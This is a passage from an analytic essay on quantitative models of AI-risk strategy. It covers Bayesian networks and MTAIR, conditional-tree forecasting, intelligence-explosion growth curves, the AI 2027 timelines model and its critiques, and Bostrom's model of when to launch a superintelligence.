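Multiplying the last two columns and adding the products gives a 10.8% chance of catastrophe. Someone who learns that progress is slow should lower this to 4.6%, partly because slow progress is evidence that there is no race. But a law that slows progress is not evidence about the race, so the probability of a race stays at 50%. The risk under the law is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 2% = 8.5%. The law therefore reduces the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and using 4.6% as the risk under the law would overstate the reduction as 6.2 points.

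An influence diagram adds decisions and values to the network, usually drawn as boxes of different shapes. Here the decision is whether to pass the law, and an arrow runs from it to the speed of progress. The value depends on the law's cost and on whether catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, the law is worth passing when it costs less than 23 units. Under the mistaken reading, it would seem worth passing at any cost up to 62 units.

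The tables grow quickly because a yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no direct causes needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities, which is 1,024 for ten causes. A network avoids this only where most variables have few direct causes. Ten yes-or-no variables with at most two direct causes each need no more than 35 probabilities, compared with 1,023 if any variable may depend on any other. The number is smaller because the modeller leaves out arrows, and each omission is a claim about the world that could be wrong.

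One shortcut for a variable with many causes is the noisy-OR rule. It needs one number per cause, the probability pᵢ that cause i would produce the effect if it were the only one present. When k causes are present,

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If an accident, a terrorist and a war would each lead to disaster with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 20%, all three together give 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 31.6%. With this rule, ten causes require only ten numbers. The rule assumes that the effect never happens without one of the listed causes, though modellers often add a small "leak" probability to allow for others. It also assumes that the causes work independently, so that none blocks or strengthens another. Many arguments about AI violate this second assumption. An AI that wants power but can't get it may be harmless, and so may one that could take power but doesn't want it. If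 so, the desire and the ability each have zero probability of leading to disaster alone, and the rule gives zero for an AI with both, which is the case people worry about.

### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute had built a network for one part of the problem three years before Dai and Muehlhauser's exchange. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon et al., 2009) presented The Uncertain Future, a web application that turned a user's beliefs into a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive.

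The Uncertain Future's start page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe would affect research, and what would happen if methods of boosting the brain sped research up. Users drew a distribution for each component, such as how long Moore's law would continue or how much computation it takes to model a brain. Experts' opinions appeared beside each question, so someone who knew nothing about nuclear war could use a specialist's figure and concentrate on computing.

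The program combined the answers in a continuous-time Bayesian network. Each variable in such a network can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of the variables that directly influence it. For instance, a nuclear war at any time might lower the yearly chance of a breakthrough from then on.

Rayhawk and colleagues argued against futurists who describe one future in detail. Many uncertain variables allow many plausible scenarios, and experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people become too confident in a specific story they can easily picture. Many users of the program discovered that they had assigned a probability of less than one half to the future they thought of as the main one.

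Users could change the probabilities but not the arrows, so they couldn't represent disagreements about what influences what. The program also went only as far as the AI's arrival date, and didn't cover whether the AI would be friendly or what anyone should do. Rayhawk and colleagues expected to add decisions later using the same mathematics, but said that the computational methods and professional experience for doing so were still limited.

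### Mapping the whole debate

A later project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), tried to include the arguments that The Uncertain Future had omitted. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), extends a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The extended diagram covers analogies with other kinds of intelligence, routes to roughly human-level AI, how abruptly its abilities might then grow, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, what safety research could change, and how humanity might lose control. In one chain of arrows, whether such an AI would behave like an agent affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects how fast its abilities would grow and then how dangerous it would be.

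The arrows mean that information about one item bears on another, whether or not one causes the other. They are enough for revising a forecast, but predicting the result of an action requires causal arrows, as the example of the law showed.

The team wanted experts to supply the probabilities but found that it first had to establish what the questions meant. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post in the project's series, says that asking experts when human-level AI will arrive is of little use if they define it differently. People who aren't already worried about "mesa-optimizers", meaning trained systems that pursue goals of their own, may also not understand a question about them well enough to answer, which would bias the results towards those who are worried. The team therefore tried pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which participants sort cards with terms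 on them into groups and explain their choices. It had tested this internally but not on outside experts, and it had no clear way to summarise the results. The post also leaves open whether numbers would add much to the map.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) put numbers into a much smaller model, an interactive influence diagram of Carlsmith's six premises that includes his reviewers' estimates as alternatives. It has no result for a few reviewers because they did not accept his way of dividing the problem. Users can also score broader arguments, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, and decide how much weight to give them relative to the six premises. Dashed arrows connect the specific considerations to these scores to remind users what to think about, but the calculation ignores the arrows, so users still do this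 weighing by intuition.

The model also doesn't use a network's main advantage over a tree, which is that it can represent dependence between premises. It gives each premise a distribution to reflect how much the reviewers disagree, and treats the six distributions as independent, although Martin and colleagues say they probably aren't. One remedy is to add a variable that influences several others. If a careless research culture both speeds up progress and reduces spending on safety, a variable for that culture would represent the connection, but somebody would have to estimate the strength of each influence.

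Participants in a workshop on the model found another missing variable. Even if alignment is hard, as Carlsmith's third premise says, some careful developers may build safe systems, which might help defend against the dangerous ones. To estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, they had to average in their heads over worlds with safe AI defenders, worlds where early accidents had already provoked a strong response, and worlds where one system advanced too fast for anyone to react. The participants wanted to split the third premise into how hard it is to build a safe system and how likely people are to build an unsafe one.

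### Extracting networks with language models

Building such models by hand is slow. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, estimates in the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that MTAIR's manual approach took 200 to 400 hours of expert time for each argument. Meyer tried to have language models do most of this work.

In Meyer's program, a language model first reads a text and writes its claims as an indented outline, with each claim's causes listed beneath it. The program then generates a question for every probability the network requires, and the language model looks for the answers in the text. Meyer tried this on a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and then on Carlsmith's report. He compared the results with networks made by hand, including an independent manual extraction, and with MTAIR's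 version of Carlsmith's argument. But two careful readers can draw different networks from the same text, and Meyer calls ground truth a "chimera" in an appendix to the thesis, so a match with one reader's network is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer.

A network's structure is probably easier to extract from a text than its probabilities, because most texts contain few of the probabilities a network needs. For example, a network of Carlsmith's argument may need the probability of a later premise when an earlier one is false. His figures don't cover that case, so any probability a language model supplies for it is the model's own forecast.

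A tidy format can also make mistakes look convincing. An illustration in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* gives existential catastrophe a probability of 5% and loss of human control 20%, with catastrophe 95% likely if control is lost and 0.1% likely otherwise. The last three figures imply a 19% probability of catastrophe, not 5%. The chapter also attributes to Carlsmith six premises with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, which differ from his own. They multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter gives 5%. Software can easily catch the arithmetic errors, but only someone who has read Carlsmith would notice that the premises are wrong.

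### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts which variables to include. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would substantially change that estimate. Anyone whose suggestion led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

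Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite answers. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life. Keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election would count, as would freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters who doubted the danger spent about a minute on each question. Some of the questions then went into a longer survey. The same eight answered all of it, and eleven experts who were worried about the danger answered part of it.

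The institute scored a question by how much its answer would be expected to change a person's forecast. If U is extinction by 2100 and c is the earlier event, the value of information is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between a new forecast q and an old forecast p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

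Suppose someone thinks extinction has a 10% probability, and she would raise that to 15% if a certain event happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. She gives the event a 50% chance. The two divergences are 0.0122 and 0.0167, so the VOI is their average, about 0.0145. Learning whether extinction will happen would have a VOI of −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325. Learning whether the event happens would therefore remove, on average, about 4.5% of her uncertainty about extinction, even though it would change her estimate by half either way.

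Most real questions scored lower. The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each would settle:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response hardly reduces the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
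| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Spending on AI is high and safety is neglected by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly wanted to see concrete harm, while the experts cared more about whether alignment had succeeded. Each question received four to eight answers, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

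McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Part of this gap comes from one person, who gave the shutting-out event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised an extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the formula, that answer scores 25%, while the other seven average about 0.5%. Without it, the ratio would be nearer six. The website questions were also at a disadvantage because nobody had written them to predict extinction. The experts rated only two of them, and gave the one on whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 a score of 4.2%, their third highest.

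A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, and it has the same problem of size. To combine four of the best questions, the institute needed forecasts for 16 scenarios. It asked only the superforecasters because the task was so demanding, and seven replied. On average, they would multiply their estimate of the risk by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did.

A strategist can use this measure to find which events would change her forecast, but not how much she should pay to learn about them. In decision analysis, the value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice now, as the traveller calculated for her train. Suppose the law that slows AI companies costs 20 units. If states are racing, the law lowers the chance of catastrophe from 19% to 15%, which saves 40 units. If they aren't, it lowers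 the chance from 2.6% to 2%, which saves 6. A government that doesn't know whether states are racing should pass the law, for an expected gain of 23 − 20 = 3 units. If it could find out first, it would pass the law only during a race, for an expected gain of 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 10 units, so the information is worth 7. If the law cost 5 units, the government should pass it in either case, so learning about the race would be worth nothing to this decision, although it would change the forecast of catastrophe just as much as before.

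### Disagreements, predictions and decisions

The clearest benefit so far has been locating disagreements. Participants in the MTAIR workshop could identify a premise that combined two questions, and the conditional trees gave an early indication that sceptics and worried experts are waiting for different events.

There is much less evidence of better predictions. The earliest conditional-tree questions resolve by 2030, and until then nobody can check whether people change their minds as they said they would. Risk modellers disagree about whether detailed models help at all. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts an engineering method and recommends dividing each scenario into steps and estimating them separately. A critic suggested that asking experts directly about the final risk would be more accurate. Krys, who builds such models, replied that narrower questions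 had worked better in his team's workshops. Experts may find narrow questions easier to answer, but this doesn't settle whether the combined result is more accurate, which Krys treated as a separate issue.

The best example in this literature of a model helping with a decision is Martin and colleagues' account of a long dispute over how to dispose of the huge oil-drilling platforms off Santa Barbara, California. The model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved then agreed on one plan, which the state legislature made law almost unanimously. The AI networks have led to nothing comparable. The people arguing about the platforms had a definite set of options and somebody with the power to choose, whereas The Uncertain Future produces a date, the numerical MTAIR model and the conditional trees produce probabilities of catastrophe,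 and none of them compares courses of action.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper from September, finds that people have become much better at developing catastrophe scenarios but still have few methods for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance. More detailed maps of the debate are unlikely to change that. It would be more informative to build an influence diagram for one proposed law with the officials who must decide on it, and see whether the diagram changes their decision.

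## Mathematical models of single strategic questions

In 2012 Muehlhauser thought people could already formalize parts of the strategic problem, though nobody could formalize all of it. A model of one question needs far fewer inputs than a map of the whole debate, and a reader can see how each input changes the answer. Researchers have since modelled how fast AI could improve itself, when it will take over AI research, and how long humanity should wait before launching a superintelligence.

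### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement becomes possible each time an AI improves itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He began with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round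 takes as well as on the return, which here is the number of new neutrons per neutron.

Yudkowsky described what low, moderate and high returns would mean for AI. If returns are low, millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before. If they are moderate, a view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy until it doubles every month to every year. If they are high, the first AI to cross the threshold rewrites its own software, acquires more hardware, and far surpasses everyone else before anybody has built a new chip factory. Yudkowsky defended the last view, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not seem to become drastically harder. He wanted each side to write down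 its curve of returns and state which historical facts would refute it.

The simplest such curve lets research capacity R grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself:

dR/dt = cRʳ

If R starts at 1, the solution is

R(t) = [1 + (1 − r)ct]^(1/(1 − r))

except when r is exactly 1, where it is e^(ct). Suppose R grows at 10% a year to begin with, so c is 0.1:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
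| After 10 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| After 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| After 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer, so growth continues at a falling percentage rate. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time. The first takes 5.9 years, the second takes 4.1, and infinitely many fit into 20 years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The curve might fit well until growth reaches some physical limit, though nobody expects an infinite quantity of research.

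Economists have a theory of what determines r. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that technology A improves at a rate δL^(β₁)A^(1 − β₂), where L is the number of researchers, β₁ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β₂ is positive because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If AI does the research and the supply of computers stays the same, L is proportional to the efficiency of the software, which is A, so r = 1 + β₁ − β₂. Growth is therefore explosive if β₁ is greater than β₂, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With β₁ at 0.7, r is 1.2 if β₂ is 0.5, and 0.8 if β₂ is 0.9.

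Small errors in r greatly change the predicted date of the singularity. In the example above, it comes after 1/(0.1 × (r − 1)) years, which is 20 years if r is 1.5 and 100 years if r is 1.1.

### The time each round takes

In the equation, improvement is continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Developers take months to design and train a large model, and engineers may need decades to replace a method of making chips. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that these delays change the result.

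Suppose r is 2 and c is 1. In continuous time, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose improvement comes in steps of one unit, and each step adds A² to A. The successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows much faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any curve of returns, however steep, if every step takes at least some fixed minimum time.

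A singularity therefore requires the steps to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and so work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and the series ends in a singularity after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, computers are only 64 times as fast after four years. Their speed then doubles monthly, and by the end of the fifth year they are about 260,000 times as fast.

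Ord thinks it very unlikely that these steps can shrink towards zero. He finds it more plausible that progress will go through several phases: growth at the pace of human researchers, a period of acceleration as AI shortens each round, a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau. His argument is a reason to think a true singularity less likely, but governments could still struggle to respond in time, because even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

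The argument also implies that early measurements can't show whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has observed. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the power law above would imply a singularity, but other curves with the same early values never reach one. The choice of measure also affects how growth looks. The odds that a chess program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, but people often say that chess programs improve steadily, because their ratings, which are logarithmic, rise by a similar number of points each year. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, which is at least observable.

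### The *AI 2027* timelines model

Other researchers have used growth curves to predict dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Lifland, one of the writers, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague predictions are more likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

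The story came with a statistical model that predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods used AI's time horizon, which the LEAP panel also forecast. This is the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were growing exponentially.

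The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would have a horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic estimated six weeks. They gave a probability of about 40% to a constant doubling time and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. They then shortened the estimated time to account for AI speeding up research along the way, and added a few months for the coder to become cheap.

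With 2,000 working hours in a year, Lifland's threshold is about 16.3 doublings away from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, these take 73 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total before any help from AI is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / 0.1 = 37 months

A 5% reduction would give 51 months, and a 15% reduction would give 28. The forecasters chose 10% by judgment and at first treated it as certain.

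The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He pointed out that infinitely many doublings on this curve take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within that time whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

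titotal also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then ran the forecasters' assumption about AI's help backwards. It implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3–30%. The second method began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the program never used that fit. Each forecaster had entered his own range of dates.

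Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve, and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical output. They rejected his broader objection that they had modelled effects without enough data. They argued that leaving out an important effect because nobody has measured it would also distort the forecast, and that theirs was the "least bad" model available. In a revised version, the two forecasters' median dates for the arrival of superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25–40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

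Other readers were divided over titotal's critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* agreed with much of the critique, and its writer had earlier experimented with the code by setting the probability of the accelerating curve to almost zero. That experiment shows the advantage of publishing a model, since a sceptic can replace one judgment and see how much the forecast changes. But Lifland's defence also concedes that the date depends heavily on judgment, and a reader of the original graphs could easily have thought the date was extrapolated from data.

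### Measured and judged inputs

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a successor to its *AI 2027*. It models how much research AI can automate and how this speeds up further automation. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counted 33 adjustable numbers in the successor. One of them, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's Thomas Kwa built an alternative with eight. If AI automates a fraction f of research tasks and does them almost instantly, human researchers can concentrate on the rest, and their work goes faster by a factor of

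1 / (1 − f)

In Kwa's model, automating half the tasks doubles the pace, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. His median date for 99% automation was in 2032. The result depended mainly on how quickly new improvements become harder to find and how readily better AI leads to more automation. Kwa described his inputs as educated guesses. He also doubted that the model could be tested against the past, because AI had automated very little AI research before 2025.

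In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced their dependence on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to set the date of the automated coder, and gave most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers:

| Method | Evidence | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's tests | Horizon of an automated coder, and whether doublings become easier |
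| Uplift | A METR experiment and a survey of Anthropic's staff | Present uplift, its doubling time, and the uplift of an automated coder |
| Revenue | Leading AI company's sales and a capability index | Revenue at the milestone, and how much growth will slow |

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If the uplift is U now, an automated coder corresponds to U*, and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, then

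wait = D × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated 2 for the present, 20 for the automated coder and five months for the doubling time. That gives 5 × log₂ 19 = 21 months, or May 2028.

The METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, but they may overrate their own tools. Replacing Kokotajlo's value of 2 with 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, while replacing it with 4 gives 13 months. Uplift is the input with the most direct evidence, yet the wait still varies by about 20 months depending on which estimate is used.

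Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident, but he had supplied the judgments for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but may still have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Agreement between three forecasters who had worked independently would be stronger evidence.

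### The forecasts against events

The story's many dated predictions let readers check progress as it happens. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and in August the group put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The story was right about the automation of coding in early 2026, but it also predicted that China would combine its AI projects and concentrate on acquiring computing power by mid-year, which had apparently not happened. The largest measured error concerned how much the public cared about AI.

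The forecasters' own dates moved later and then earlier over the same period. Lifland's median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, partly because of corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount.

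The biggest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

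The new evidence is partly a matter of judgment. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, with a central estimate of 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, these figures imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8), with a range of 1.2 to 2.4.

Still, the forecasts of 2025 now look better than many critics expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, confirmed that most other predictions had been too slow. This does not show that the accelerating curve in the original model was right. The model's forecast could come true even if the curve is wrong, because AI helps with research, which the model represented separately, or because two errors cancel.

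A forecast date also gives little help in deciding what to do. The August version made some progress on this, because its forecasts explicitly assume that development goes as fast as technology allows and the model now simulates the training of the leading AI. Someone considering a limit on computing power can run the model with and without the limit and compare the dates, but would still need to know what the extra time is worth.

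### How long to wait before launching

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to answer that for people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

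(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, about 97%. The comparison is with never launching at all. The result also depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

People could usually delay a technology until it is safer instead of giving it up. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and P the risk that a launch today would kill everyone. Suppose safety research reduces P exponentially at rate k, from p₀ to p₀e^(−kt) after t years.

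Consider waiting a very short time dt. A person gains dt years of ordinary life. The risk falls by kP dt, and since success is worth 1/m₁ years, this adds kP dt/m₁ years to her expectation. But she has a chance m₀ dt of dying before the launch, and would then lose the (1 − P)/m₁ years that it offers on average. The gain and the loss are equal when

1 + kP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

and solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

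P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

If the risk is higher than this, people should wait until it has fallen that far. If it is already lower, they should launch at once. Bostrom gets the same answer in his Appendix A by finding the launch date that maximises expected years of life:

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Putting this date into p₀e^(−kt) gives back the formula for P.

With m₀ = 0.025, m₁ = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, the threshold is 19.4%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. Waiting that long gives a life expectancy of about 899 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

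Earlier models mostly asked what would be best for humanity's whole future. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. Among the models he lists is one that Binder published in 2021, which weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Suppose those other dangers have a chance μ of causing extinction each year, and a successful launch removes them. Humanity survives with probability

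e^(−μt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))

which is highest when the launch risk has fallen to μ/(k + μ). If μ is 0.1% and k is again 0.1, that is just under 1%, and the wait is about 39 years.

The table compares the two rules for a starting risk of 50%. The figures are illustrative, not results from either paper.

| Yearly rate of safety progress, k | Wait that maximises present people's life expectancy | Wait that minimises the risk of extinction |
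|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 3% | 4 years | 91 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 65 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 39 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 11 years |

The assumptions about AI are the same in both columns. Waiting 39 years in the 10% case reduces the launch risk from 19% to 1%, but it also lowers present people's life expectancy from 899 years to 545, because many of them die before the launch. The rules disagree most when safety research is slow. Waiting then gives present people too little extra safety to justify the deaths, but it is still worthwhile for a civilisation that faces only a 0.1% yearly risk.

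Binder noticed that better safety research can make a catastrophe more likely. A government that fears for its own survival may put the yearly danger of waiting at 1% rather than 0.1%, and would then accept a launch risk of about 9%. If researchers publish a technique that lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, that government launches, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

### Refinements to the timing rule

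Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years, and so gain less from the long life that a launch might bring. Discounting the future at 3% a year lowers the threshold in the main example to 15.7% and lengthens the wait to 11.6 years. Making life after the launch better has little effect, because its length already outweighs everything else. Even if life became infinitely better, the threshold would rise only to 20% and the wait would shorten by about four months. Better medicine before the launch matters more. If it doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, they should wait nearly 16 years.

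Safety research may not progress at a constant rate either. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study the system itself and use it to help them. Under this assumption, the best policy in his model for many inputs is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developing the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

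In a further version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test whenever safety work has reduced it by another fifth. The best plan then depends on the test results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer wait if it fails. Muehlhauser similarly hoped that early recommendations would both make progress and produce information. The plan works only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a failed test.

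Bostrom does not treat the results as policy advice, since no single person controls the date. A badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or armies, or become permanent. He finds it less risky for a leading company to use some of its lead for safety work, but notes that such leads currently last only a few months.

### Objections to counting only present people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this paper reckless, though he says Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI as much as almost anyone. He objects that it leaves out future generations, the subject on which Bostrom built much of his reputation. Because the paper states this limitation, Bostrom can disown its conclusion when challenged, while others use the conclusion to justify haste. Häggström also thinks the model ignores what people want, since few would accept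 even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He believes nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Commenters on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, made similar criticisms. One said that the moral assumption had settled the answer in advance, because if only present people count and only AI can greatly extend their lives, they should obviously gamble on it. Living people also care about their children and about humanity's survival, so a model that leaves this out does not represent even their own interests.

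Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this moral view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament. He thinks it useful to work out what each part implies, and had written several earlier papers from the opposite perspective. He added that governments already give far more weight to present citizens than to people who might live thousands of years from now.

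Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the simple model. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. It leaves out fairness between people, and there may be moral reasons to treat a deliberate killing differently from a technological risk. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it means that nobody can cite the 97% figure as a level of risk that society should accept.

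Several people complained that the model treats death as the worst outcome, even though a failed launch could instead leave most people in permanent servitude to an AI or whoever controls it. The formula can include this outcome if someone assigns it a value. If failure were as bad as success is good, the threshold in the main example would fall by half, to 9.7%, and the wait would grow to about 16 years.

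Bostrom's reply leaves open how much weight his component should have in a complete view, and the answer is very sensitive to that weight. One commenter proposed a test in which present people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the main example, their life expectancy would fall from 899 years to 809, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 7%.

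## Weighing separate arguments without a single model

Bostrom's timing model and the *AI 2027* growth curves each address one question. A strategist who uses them still has to weigh the results against expert opinion, past experience and moral objections. She could build all of this into one larger model, or she could draw a separate conclusion from each line of argument and then decide how much weight to give each. GiveWell faced the same choice when it began comparing malaria nets with research on climate change, and Karnofsky defended the second approach at length.

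### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

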